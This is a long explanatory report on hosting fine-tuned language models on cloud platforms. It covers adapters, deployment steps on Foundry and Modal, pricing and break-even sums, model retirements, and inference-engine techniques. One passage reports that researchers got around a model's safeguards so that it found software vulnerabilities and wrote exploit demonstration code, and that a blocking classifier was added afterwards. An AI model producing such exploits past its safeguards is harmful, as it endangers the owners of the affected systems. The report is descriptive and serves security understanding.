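# Deploying fine-tuned language models on cloud platforms: hosting, scaling, release decisions and safety

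## What happens when someone presses "deploy"

A language model is a very large collection of numbers and the software that uses them to continue a piece of text. Deploying one means loading the numbers onto a computer with enough memory, keeping the software running, and opening a web address, called an endpoint, where other programs send prompts and receive the model's answers. A few years ago this was a project for an engineering team. Cloud companies now sell it as a service that customers start by filling in a form or typing a single command, and the customer or a stranger has often adapted the model from another organisation's work.

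### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's weights are numbers set during training. The base developer, the organisation that trains the model, runs an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues this process with a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters or several thousand good answers to customers' questions. Some base developers keep their weights private. Others, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, publish weights that anyone can download, and outsiders can fine-tune and host these open-weight models where the licence allows.

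Fine-tuning can change every weight, which produces a second file as large as the original. Another method produces a much smaller file called an adapter, most often using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For example, if a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). The model then uses W + BA, where BA is multiplied by a scaling factor. B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

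The saving carries over to hosting. Databricks, a data-software company, describes an endpoint that uses vLLM, an open-source inference engine (software that runs a model and answers requests). vLLM loads the base model once and applies the adapter specified in each request, so one set of GPUs, the processors on which large models run, can serve several fine-tuned models.

Hosting language models is a specialty of its own because the models are so large. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, contrast the neural networks that companies used to serve, typically under a gigabyte, with current models of tens to hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 32 billion weights take up 64 GB of GPU memory before the first request arrives. Each conversation in progress also needs space in the KV cache, the GPU memory that holds its attention state, and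 a long conversation can take up tens of gigabytes.

### Three levels of hosting

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's reference text, distinguishes three service models: infrastructure, platform and software as a service. For language models, the three differ in which parts of the work the provider and the customer each do. With infrastructure, the customer rents a machine with GPUs and little else. With a platform, a company runs the model its customer has picked. The nearest equivalent to software as a service is a finished model that the customer calls through an API, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another.

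| | Rented GPU machine | Platform that runs your model | Finished model's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cloud company owns it; customer picks the machine | Platform | Provider |
| Engine, updates, security patches | Customer | Platform | Provider |
| Model | Customer's choice | Customer's choice, sometimes only from a catalogue | Provider's model, or a fine-tuned version of it |
| Content filter | Customer, if anyone | Varies by platform | Provider, usually on by default |
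| Users | Customer | Customer, through the platform's login system | Customer; the provider also watches for misuse |

The customer's share of the first column is large. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) lists obtaining GPU machines, operating Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many computers), setting up the network and logins, choosing and running an engine, patching security holes and building the monitoring. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rents out its larger GPU machines with eight GPUs each, so a customer whose model needs one must find work for the other seven or pay for them idle. Microsoft is describing the alternative to its own product, but Frye, Navani and colleagues (2026), who work for the rival cloud company Modal, give much the same list in *Introducing Modal Auto Endpoints*. Modal also sells a product that takes on this work.

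A customer who uses a finished model through an API avoids nearly all of this but gives up some freedom. Microsoft runs the machines and the endpoint for the models it offers this way. Its content filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers and can block them, is on by default for these models, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*. Microsoft evaluates prompts and answers in real time for the models it sells directly, "base or fine-tuned", and looks for patterns of misuse.

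A customer may move from one column to another without noticing. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models, the portal picks the deployment type automatically based on the selected model, according to Microsoft's overview. OpenAI models are deployed with the filter, but open-weight models from the Hugging Face part of the catalogue go to Managed Compute, which did not have it, at least during the preview.

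### One deployment on Foundry, step by step

Foundry's Managed Compute runs open-weight models on GPUs that Microsoft manages. Microsoft made it generally available on 20 November 2026 with more than 150 models (Bableshwar, 2026, *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute*). Before deploying a model, the customer needs an Azure subscription, a Foundry project, a role with permission to deploy, and a quota, which is Microsoft's approval to use a given number of GPUs of a given type. Quota for ordinary Azure machines does not count.

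Microsoft's *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)* describes the steps for the preview, and Bableshwar's shorter account of the general release gives them in the same order. The customer opens the catalogue and picks a model. The model's card lists its licence, suitable tasks and deployment templates.

Choosing a template is the step that replaces the engineering. A template is a named bundle of settings that fixes the inference engine, the type and number of GPUs, and the context length, meaning how much text the model can take in at once, in tokens (fragments of words). For Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, Microsoft offered four:

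| Engine | GPUs | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1 × Nvidia A100 | 40,000 tokens |
| vLLM | 1 × Nvidia H100 | 40,000 tokens |
| vLLM | 2 × Nvidia A100 | 128,000 tokens |
| vLLM | 2 × Nvidia H100 | 128,000 tokens |

The table is probably based on memory requirements, which the customer doesn't have to calculate. Each of these GPUs has 80 GB. If the weights take 64 GB, a single GPU has little memory left for conversations, and long documents need a second one.

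The customer then chooses the number of replicas, the running copies of the model, which Microsoft calls "model instances". Microsoft advises starting with one. The wizard displays the hourly cost, and the customer ticks a box to acknowledge it and presses Deploy. Microsoft finds free GPUs of the right type, starts a container (a packaged copy of the engine that Microsoft has built and scanned) and loads the weights from its own storage. It has already copied the weights there from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Deployment usually takes 10 to 15 minutes. The status then changes from "Creating" to "Succeeded", and the customer can try a few prompts in a test window called the Playground.

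A script can also deploy a model. Bableshwar's example deploys DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, as one replica spread over four AMD MI300X GPUs. The key settings are the model, the template and the GPU type. At the $7.91 per GPU-hour that Microsoft listed for the MI300X in June, the replica costs about $760 a day. To call it, an application sends its request to the same Foundry address it would use for any other model and puts the deployment's name in the "model" field. An application that already uses a commercial model through Foundry can switch by changing that name.

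Most failures at this stage are easy to notice. The deployment ends with the status "Failed" if the template belongs to a different version of the model or the quota does not cover the GPU type. If a region has no spare GPUs, Microsoft suggests trying another GPU type or region. Requests with the wrong deployment name return a 404 error.

Managed Compute was slower to accept models that customers had fine-tuned themselves. Microsoft opened its June announcement by promising deployment of weights "you trained somewhere else", but at the end it listed support for both full weights and LoRA adapters as planned. Hugging Face (2026) still listed both as planned in July. Microsoft says a separate Foundry route, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, does accept fine-tuned weights from outside.

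### Modal's single command

Modal went further in June 2026 and reduced the form to one line:

```
modal endpoint create --name agent --model zai-org/GLM-5.2-FP8
```

The line gives the endpoint a name and picks an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Modal chooses the GPUs and the engine's settings from a recipe it has tuned for that model. Where the model supports it, the recipe also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them. Modal adds replicas when load rises and removes them when it falls.

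The two companies disagree about how much the customer should see. Microsoft describes the template as "the only knob you turn". Frye and colleagues object that with most managed hosts the serving software is a black box, and that customers who cannot read and change the code do not really control the service. Modal therefore gives customers the generated source file for every endpoint, which they can inspect, copy and adapt. The file records which engine and settings produced the answers, which is useful evidence for anyone reviewing the deployment later. A Foundry template also has a name and a version, but both Microsoft's and Bableshwar's sample scripts pin the model to a numbered version and ask for the "latest" template, so the same script run a month later could start the same model with different settings.

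Modal's command also accepts the customer's own weights, from Hugging Face or Modal's storage. The customer names a compatible model that Modal already supports, and Modal serves the customer's weights with that model's recipe.

### What the template settled, and what nobody asked

The template and the platform together set options that used to need a specialist: the engine, the GPU type and count, the context length, the precision of the stored weights, the number of requests to handle at once, and the method for detecting a failed replica. On Foundry, Microsoft also applies engine upgrades and security patches to running deployments without any action by the customer. The sample script in Microsoft's deployment instructions turns on an option that moves the deployment to new default versions of the model as Microsoft publishes them, so customers who copy the script get that setting too.

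The form has no step for a safety test. Hugging Face describes five stages a model passes before entering the Foundry catalogue, which include a licence review, a search for hidden executable code, a scan of the engine for known security holes, and tests of speed and the endpoint's response format. None of them tests how the model responds to dangerous requests. The sample request in Microsoft's instructions is for the capital of France, which shows little more than that the model is running.

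There is no step for filters either. During the preview of Managed Compute, Microsoft did not put its built-in filters between the user and the model, and told customers who wanted filtering to call its separate safety service from their own application. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reported that Foundry's guardrails with custom rules were still in private preview when Managed Compute left preview.

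Each platform has a default rule for who can call a new endpoint. On Foundry, a new deployment inherits its account's access rules. Anyone with the right role can call it, and so can any program that holds the account's key, including programs that received the key months earlier for another model. Modal requires a secret token unless the customer adds `--unauthenticated` to the command, which works only if the target Modal environment allows public endpoints. Neither default opens the endpoint to the whole internet, but if a public website holds the key or token, every visitor can use the model through the site, and the platform can identify only the website as the caller.

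The defaults differ most in how deployments shut down. A Foundry deployment made with the wizard has no end date, and the instructions say to delete it to stop the charges. Microsoft does describe scaling to zero when traffic stops, but the wizard's steps include no setting for it, so an abandoned endpoint will show up on the bill. Modal's *Endpoints* explains that an idle endpoint scales to zero by default and then has no computing cost. It stays reachable and starts up again for the next caller, so an abandoned one may go unnoticed.

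These gaps are design choices. Hugging Face's *Configuration*, the guide to its hosting service, describes three access settings (private, which is the default, open to anyone with a Hugging Face account, or public) and a menu for how long the endpoint can sit idle before it scales to zero, with one hour as the default. It lists no field for safety tests either.

### The parties

An example in Modal's documentation shows how many organisations can be involved in one endpoint. It deploys a version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba, the base developer, trained the underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B. AI Singapore, a national research programme, fine-tuned it, and Hugging Face stores and distributes the result. Modal is the platform, the company that hosts and runs the model for a customer. The deployer is whoever runs the command that puts the model into service.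 The end users are the people who write to the model through the deployer's application, and they may not know that any of the others are involved.

One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own staff is both fine-tuner and deployer, and its employees are the end users. A laboratory that sells its own model through its own API is both base developer and platform. It matters which roles an organisation has taken on because the law attaches different duties to each. Each party also has different information. The base developer knows how its own model behaved in testing, and the fine-tuner knows what went into the extra dataset. The platform can see the account, the model's name and the volume of traffic, but only the deployer knows what the service is for. The deployment procedure does not bring this information together. When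 the SEA-LION command runs, Modal fetches the weights from Hugging Face and starts charging the deployer, but no message goes to AI Singapore or Alibaba.

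## Choosing where to host a fine-tuned model

Foundry's Managed Compute and Modal both charge for GPU time. Other hosts charge by the token, or only for the minutes the model is in use. At low traffic, the choice of host can change the cost of running a model by a factor of twenty. It also affects how long users wait, which country the data goes to, and whether the deployer can move the model if the host stops supporting it.

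### Four ways to host

A shared service, which platforms call "serverless", is usually the cheapest place to start. The platform keeps a popular base model running for many customers, applies the deployer's adapter to the deployer's requests, and charges by the token. Because the base model is already running, users rarely wait for it to load, and a month without traffic costs little or nothing.

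Fireworks AI runs adapters without a dedicated deployment only for a few listed base models. The list is shorter than the company's general pay-per-token catalogue, so a deployer can train an adapter on a model from that catalogue and then find that the adapter needs its own GPU.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has a similar option for models that customers fine-tune inside Bedrock, its AI service. AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* lists three of Amazon's own Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, in two US regions. The price list, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, also includes a customised Qwen3 32B at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.78 per million output tokens. A team's choice of training method can rule out the cheapest host before it compares prices. According to Barking Iguana, a blog about AWS's AI services, AWS offers a pay-per-token option for adapters and similar small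 changes, but a model in which training changed every weight needs reserved capacity.

Microsoft normally charges a fee per token for a fine-tuned OpenAI model on Azure, plus an hourly hosting fee that applies even when nobody calls the model. A Developer tier has no hourly fee, but Microsoft does not guarantee its availability and intends it for evaluation. If nobody calls a deployment for 15 days, Microsoft deletes it but keeps the model, which the customer can deploy again.

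With Bedrock Custom Model Import, the deployer uploads weights to Amazon's storage, and AWS runs them on hardware that it chooses and measures in "Custom Model Units". AWS charges for each unit by the minute, in five-minute blocks, while a copy of the model is active, and removes the copy after five minutes without a request. At the US price of $0.05718 per unit per minute, a Llama model with 8 billion weights needs two units and costs $6.86 an hour, while the 70-billion version needs eight units and costs $27.45 an hour. The service accepts only certain model families, which Barking Iguana lists as Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Flan, GPTBigCode, Qwen2 to Qwen3, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

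The formula in AWS's *Calculate the cost of running a custom model* understates the cost. It multiplies the per-minute price by the number of five-minute blocks divided by 60, which would put an hour of the 8-billion-parameter model at about two cents. Counting five minutes for each block gives the correct $6.86.

A dedicated endpoint reserves one or more GPUs for one deployer's model. Other customers' traffic can't slow it down, and it can run most open-weight models, including versions that the deployer fine-tuned elsewhere. The price depends on the GPU and the hours, not the traffic. Together AI's *Pricing* lists an Nvidia H100 at $5.49 an hour and bills only for the minutes when a replica is ready to answer. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 an hour for the same GPU, bills by the second and does not charge for start-up. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, which the company last verified on 1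 December 2026, lists it at $4.41. The gap is wider for AMD's MI300X. DigitalOcean charges $2.59 an hour, and Microsoft listed $7.91 in June. But a host whose engine produces twice as many tokens per second can charge twice as much for the GPU and still cost the same per token.

The fourth option is to rent only the GPU and manage the server yourself. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists Together's H100 rental at $3.99 an hour on demand in July, or $3.09 with a commitment of about six months. Together's dedicated endpoint on the same type of GPU costs $1.50 an hour more than the on-demand rental, or about $1,080 a month, and includes the engine, updates and monitoring. If managing the server takes an engineer more than a day or two a month, renting only the GPU probably costs more.

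| | Adapter on a shared service | Bedrock Custom Model Import | Dedicated endpoint | Rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Per token, sometimes plus a hosting fee | Per minute while a copy is active | Per minute or second while a replica runs | Per hour, used or not |
| Wait after a quiet spell | Usually short | Tens of seconds | None if a replica stays on | None if the engine stays on |
| Models | Adapters on listed base models | Listed model families | Most open-weight models the platform supports | Any that fit in memory |
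| Control of engine and settings | Platform | AWS | Varies; Modal shares the code | Deployer |
| Data location | Few regions | Three US regions and Frankfurt | Often a choice, sometimes for a surcharge | Wherever the machine is |
| Moving elsewhere | Possible if the deployer can download the adapter and the base model is open | Deployer already holds the weights | Simple if the deployer keeps the weights | Deployer holds everything |

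These prices can go out of date within months. An older Together price list had the H100 endpoint at $3.36 an hour, and the price has since risen by more than 60 per cent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40 per cent as demand for AI models surged. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, found that the median price for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For the group that includes the H100 and the older A100, the median rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. This group also contains cheaper chips, so an H100 will probably cost more than that.

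### The break-even calculation

Renting a GPU costs the same as using a shared service when the number of tokens processed per hour equals the GPU's hourly price divided by the service's price per token. With a GPU at $3 an hour and tokens at $0.30 per million, that is 10 million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 per second, day and night.

DigitalOcean sells both kinds of hosting, so its prices can be compared directly. It charges $4.41 an hour for an H100 endpoint and $0.20 per million tokens, input or output, for Ministral 3 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The break-even point is therefore about 22 million tokens an hour, or 6,125 a second. The table shows the same calculation for the other H100 prices, with the shared price held at $0.20.

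| One H100 | Price per hour | 30-day month | Break-even, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, rented GPU (July) | $3.99 | $2,873 | 5,540 |
| DigitalOcean, dedicated endpoint | $4.41 | $3,175 | 6,125 |
| Together AI, dedicated endpoint | $5.49 | $3,953 | 7,625 |
| Fireworks AI, dedicated endpoint | $8.00 | $5,760 | 11,110 |

The speeds in the last column matter only if the GPU can reach them. A GPU processes a prompt much faster than it writes an answer, so a service that summarises long documents may reach 6,125 tokens a second when one that writes long answers does not. If the GPU can manage only 4,000 tokens a second, DigitalOcean's dedicated endpoint costs $0.31 per million tokens even at full load, so the shared service is cheaper at every level of traffic.

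Most services run far below capacity. If the H100 could handle 6,125 tokens a second but the deployer's traffic averaged 5 per cent of that, it would process about 306 tokens a second, or 794 million a month. The shared service would cost $159 for the month. The endpoint would still cost $3,175, or $4.00 per million tokens, which is twenty times the shared price.

The $159 is the price of using Ministral as Mistral released it. DigitalOcean also stores customers' own models for $5 a month and runs them on dedicated endpoints, so at 5 per cent use the fine-tuned version costs about $3,000 a month more than the original. That may be worth paying, but a longer prompt is a cheap alternative to test first. Adding 1,000 tokens of instructions and examples to a request costs $0.0002 at the shared price, so $3,000 would cover the added tokens in 15 million requests.

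Comparing per-token pricing with GPU rental is fairer when the platform charges by the token to run a fine-tuned model. With three input tokens for every output token, a customised Qwen3 32B on AWS costs about $0.35 per million tokens on average. A rented DigitalOcean H100 must process roughly 3,550 tokens a second to match that price.

Scaling to zero can make a low-traffic service much cheaper to host, but only if the traffic comes in bursts. The 8-billion-parameter model on Bedrock Custom Model Import, in use for 72 minutes a day (5 per cent of the time), costs between $8 and $9 a day if all the requests come in one stretch. If one short request arrives every four minutes instead, AWS never removes the copy and the day costs $165. Fireworks by default waits an hour before it scales an idle endpoint to zero, so one request every 50 minutes keeps an H100 running all day, which costs $192.

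### Data location and portability

Rules about where data may go can remove the cheapest option. A German hospital that fine-tuned a model on discharge letters may have to keep patients' data in the European Union. It could not then use AWS's pay-per-token hosting for customised models, which is available only in two US regions. AWS's Custom Model Import runs in Frankfurt but costs 25 per cent more there, or $8.57 an hour for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fireworks charges one and a half times its normal price for deployments that must stay in one region.

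Microsoft's deployment types differ in where data and model weights may be stored. Standard keeps data in the region of the deployment, and the only European region it offers for fine-tuned OpenAI models is Sweden Central. Global Standard is cheaper, but Microsoft may temporarily store the fine-tuned weights outside the geography the customer picked. The location of the weights can matter as much as that of the prompts, because a model can memorise parts of its training data.

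Whether a fine-tuned model can be moved to another host depends on which files the deployer has. Fireworks AI lets customers download adapters they trained there, but its *Deploying Trained Models* warns that an adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, which may differ from the public copy on Hugging Face. A deployer who saved only the adapter may be unable to reproduce the model elsewhere, so it makes sense to download the base model too. Together accepts adapters from Hugging Face or Amazon's storage, so a deployer with the right files can move between hosts in either direction. A deployer who fine-tunes a private model such as GPT-4o cannot download the base model and can run the result only where the base developer allows it.

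### When the base model goes away

Customers who depend on OpenAI for fine-tuning are losing the ability to train new models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

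Existing fine-tuned models keep working only as long as their base models do. In April, OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and several others to shut down on 23 October 2026. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano in its first week, in April 2025, got eighteen months of use. OpenAI recommends replacing these models with base models such as GPT-5.4 mini, which lack the customer's training. After 6 January, customers cannot redo that training through OpenAI's self-serve platform. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers kept tests of their models, to shut down on 30 November. Customers who had not copied their tests would have to rebuild them before judging a replacement.

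OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. It can retire preview models with two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. The notice is long enough for a small project, but a hospital or bank that has to repeat its testing and approvals may find six months tight.

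Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models, but on a different timetable. For existing customers, it has extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and will run the resulting models until 31 March 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog). For the GPT-4.1 family, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and deployments last another year. Both clouds will therefore eventually retire the same base model, but they may do so on different dates.

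Companies that train and host open-weight models are advertising an alternative. In *Together Post-Training* (November 2026), Together AI offers to fine-tune models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into custom models that the customer owns. Fireworks sells a similar service. Owning the model is useful only if the customer has downloaded the weights and the licence allows use elsewhere. The customer can then move the model to another host if the platform drops it or raises its prices.

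Retraining can also be cheap. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17* describes how to fine-tune a small classifier on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. At Together's prices, $17 pays for about three hours of an H100 endpoint. The figure is for a small model with a narrow task and excludes preparing data and testing the result, which costs most deployers more. Still, it suggests that a deployer who has kept the training data and tests has most of what is hard to replace.

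### The Fable and Mythos suspension

Modal's launch post of 23 June 2026 used a different event to promote its service. In it, Frye and colleagues warned that providers of proprietary models can "suddenly retract access", and linked to a notice from Anthropic. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June, and both were offline three days later. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity.

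According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export-control powers on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

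The government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. This account comes from one party to the dispute, although the dates match press reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there separately. Bove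 (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Modal was right that customers can lose access to a proprietary model overnight. But Anthropic acted under a government order, and the loss was temporary. It affected two models that had been on sale for three days, so an application that could switch to another Anthropic model would have kept working. OpenAI's retirement of fine-tuned models is more relevant to a deployer because it is permanent.

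Running an open-weight model on Modal would have avoided this outage, because the order named two Anthropic models. It would not protect a deployer from an order addressed to Modal, or from Modal closing the account. A deployer could cover those cases by keeping a copy of the weights in its own storage and having a second host on which someone has already started the model once. With a self-hosted model, the deployer would also have to notice and fix ways around the safeguards, as Anthropic did during those weeks.

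## How a server runs a language model for many users

The break-even prices in the previous section depend on how many tokens a GPU can process per second. For the same model on the same GPU, that number can vary by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on how the inference engine shares the GPU among users. Most of the sharing techniques date from 2022 to 2024.

### Prefill and decode

An engine answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the prompt through the model, many tokens at a time, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, running the full model for each, because every token depends on the ones before it.

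Noor and colleagues describe prefill as limited by computation and decode as limited by memory speed. In both phases, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory before using them. During prefill, it reads each weight once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. During decode, a GPU serving a single conversation produces only one token each time it reads the weights. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, and an Nvidia H100 can read at most about 3.35 TB a second. Each token therefore takes at least about 4.8 milliseconds, which limits the conversation to about 210 tokens a second however fast the GPU can calculate. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured 140 tokens a second for Qwen3-8B on an H100 handling one request at a time.

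Users notice the two phases as two delays. Time to first token includes any queueing and prefill. Time per token, also called inter-token latency, is the gap between tokens during decode. The whole answer takes roughly the time to first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of remaining tokens. In another of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B received 16 requests a second, each with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The average time to first token was 72 milliseconds and the time per token was 23.5 milliseconds, so a complete answer took about 3.1 seconds.

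### How much memory a conversation needs

To produce the next token, the model's attention layers look back at every earlier token through two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Recomputing them at every step would be very slow, so the engine stores them in the KV cache. For most models, its size follows from a short formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

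The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. A model with 8 billion weights might have 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers. Each token then takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB.

An 80 GB GPU has about 72 GB available if the engine keeps a tenth free as a safety margin. The weights take 16 GB, which leaves 56 GB, enough for 52 such conversations. The engine also needs some working space, so the real number is slightly lower.

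The table compares this calculation with a real server. Verma loaded Qwen3-14B into vLLM on one H100 and let vLLM use 85 per cent of the GPU's memory. vLLM reported a KV cache of 245,088 tokens. Verma divided this by the length of the conversation to get the limits, but did not test them with live requests.

| Tokens per conversation | 8 billion weights, by the formula | Qwen3-14B, from the reported cache size |
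|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 208 conversations | 119 |
| 8,192 | 52 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 26 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 13 | 7 |

The formula also explains why the Foundry template limits Qwen3-32B to 40,000 tokens on one GPU. The model has 64 layers and needs 256 KiB per token, so a 40,000-token conversation takes 10.5 GB. The GPU has room for only one such conversation alongside the weights.

A deployer rarely has to set the size of the KV cache. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current version of vLLM sets it. The engine runs the model once on dummy input to measure how much working memory it needs, reserves memory for that and for the weights, and gives the rest to the cache. The engine's start-up log is a better guide than the formula, which does not fit models that compress the cache or attend to only a limited number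 of previous tokens.

### Continuous batching

Engines group requests into a batch so that one read of 16 GB of weights produces a token for many users instead of one. The simplest method, static batching, runs a group of requests together and starts the next group only when every answer is complete. A request with a ten-token answer therefore keeps its place in the batch until a 500-token answer in the same batch is finished, and new requests wait for the whole batch.

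Orca, a research system from 2022, introduced continuous batching, also called iteration-level batching, which engines now use. After every pass through the model, the engine removes finished answers from the batch, admits waiting requests if the KV cache has room for them, and runs the next pass on the whole batch. A new request therefore waits for one pass, typically tens of milliseconds, unless memory is full.

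Verma measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on one H100, using vLLM and answers of up to 256 tokens. The costs are based on a GPU price of $4 an hour.

| Batching | Output tokens per second | GPU cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 140 | $7.96 |
| Static, 8 requests | 947 | $1.17 |
| Static, 32 requests | 3,377 | $0.33 |
| Static, 128 requests | 10,230 | $0.11 |
| Continuous | 17,686 | $0.06 |

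Running 128 requests at once instead of one raised output 73-fold, while the average time for an answer rose only from 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. Continuous batching added another 70 per cent, though part of that may come from running more than 128 requests at once. All the requests were waiting at the start, which is the best case for an engine. A service with three users at a time will get results like those in the top rows of the table, whatever software it runs.

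The previous section put the break-even speed for a DigitalOcean H100 at 6,125 tokens a second. Qwen3-14B, which is about the size of the Ministral model used in that calculation, generated 8,750 tokens a second in Verma's test on maths questions. An H100 can therefore pass the break-even speed with a model of this size, but only if enough requests are waiting to keep the batch full.

Someone who rents a bare GPU can lose most of its capacity by choosing the wrong software. Hugging Face's Transformers library is a common way to try out a model. When Verma used it to answer 256 maths questions one at a time, Qwen3-8B produced 24 tokens a second. With vLLM, the model produced 13,392 tokens a second on the same questions. A deployer who wraps Transformers in a small web server will see no error, but requests will queue for a long time and the GPU bill will seem far too high for the traffic.

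With continuous batching, the prefill for one user's long document can delay the next token for everyone else, so their answers visibly stall. Sarathi-Serve, a 2024 system, cuts long prompts into chunks and processes each chunk alongside other users' decode steps. vLLM now offers this too, with a setting for how many tokens to process in one pass.

The best token limit depends on the model and the load. Verma tried several limits on two Qwen models at 16 requests per second. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens cut the average time to first token from 103 to 72 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds for Qwen3-32B. A wait of several seconds for a 512-token prompt means that requests were queueing, so the larger model was probably close to its maximum speed. The slowdown may be due more to overload than to model size. Either way, a deployer should measure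 again after changing the model.

### Paged memory

Continuous batching can fill a batch only if the KV cache has room. Early engines wasted most of their cache memory because they kept each conversation's cache in one unbroken stretch. An answer's length isn't known in advance, so they reserved enough for the longest one allowed. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache in such systems held actual tokens.

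Their solution, PagedAttention, became the basis of vLLM. It borrows an old idea from operating systems, which divide a computer's memory into small pages and hand them out as programs need them. With the 8-billion-weight model from above, it works as follows:

1. The engine divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, 2 MiB each.
2. A request with a 100-token prompt receives seven blocks, which can be anywhere in memory. A table records where they are and in which order to read them.
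3. The seventh block has 12 free places, so the first 12 tokens of the answer go there. For the next token the engine assigns an eighth block.
4. When the answer ends, the engine returns all the blocks to the pool.

A conversation that ends after 300 tokens has used 19 blocks, or 38 MiB. Allocating memory in blocks always wastes less than one block per conversation. If the engine had reserved space for 8,192 tokens, it would have tied up 1 GiB.

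Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on Nvidia A100 GPUs with models of 13 to 175 billion weights. They took the lengths of prompts and answers from real ChatGPT conversations and from a set of short instructions. At the same latency, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best existing systems, including Orca, which they reimplemented because it was not public. On the long ChatGPT conversations, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of an idealised Orca that knew the length of every answer beforehand. The advantage shrank when memory was plentiful and the texts were short.

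The models in these tests also needed far more cache than current ones. Meta's OPT model with 13 billion weights took 800 KiB per token, six times as much as the example above. Memory probably limits a small modern model with short conversations less often than it limited models in 2023, so paging would help less.

Paging slows the GPU, which must look up where each block is. Kwon and colleagues found that the attention step took 20 to 26 per cent longer, though it is only one part of each pass. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that paging slowed one widely used attention program by up to 37 per cent in prefill and 12 per cent in decode, and they proposed a way to manage memory without paging. Paging has nevertheless become the standard approach. SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival, also stores its cache in pages.

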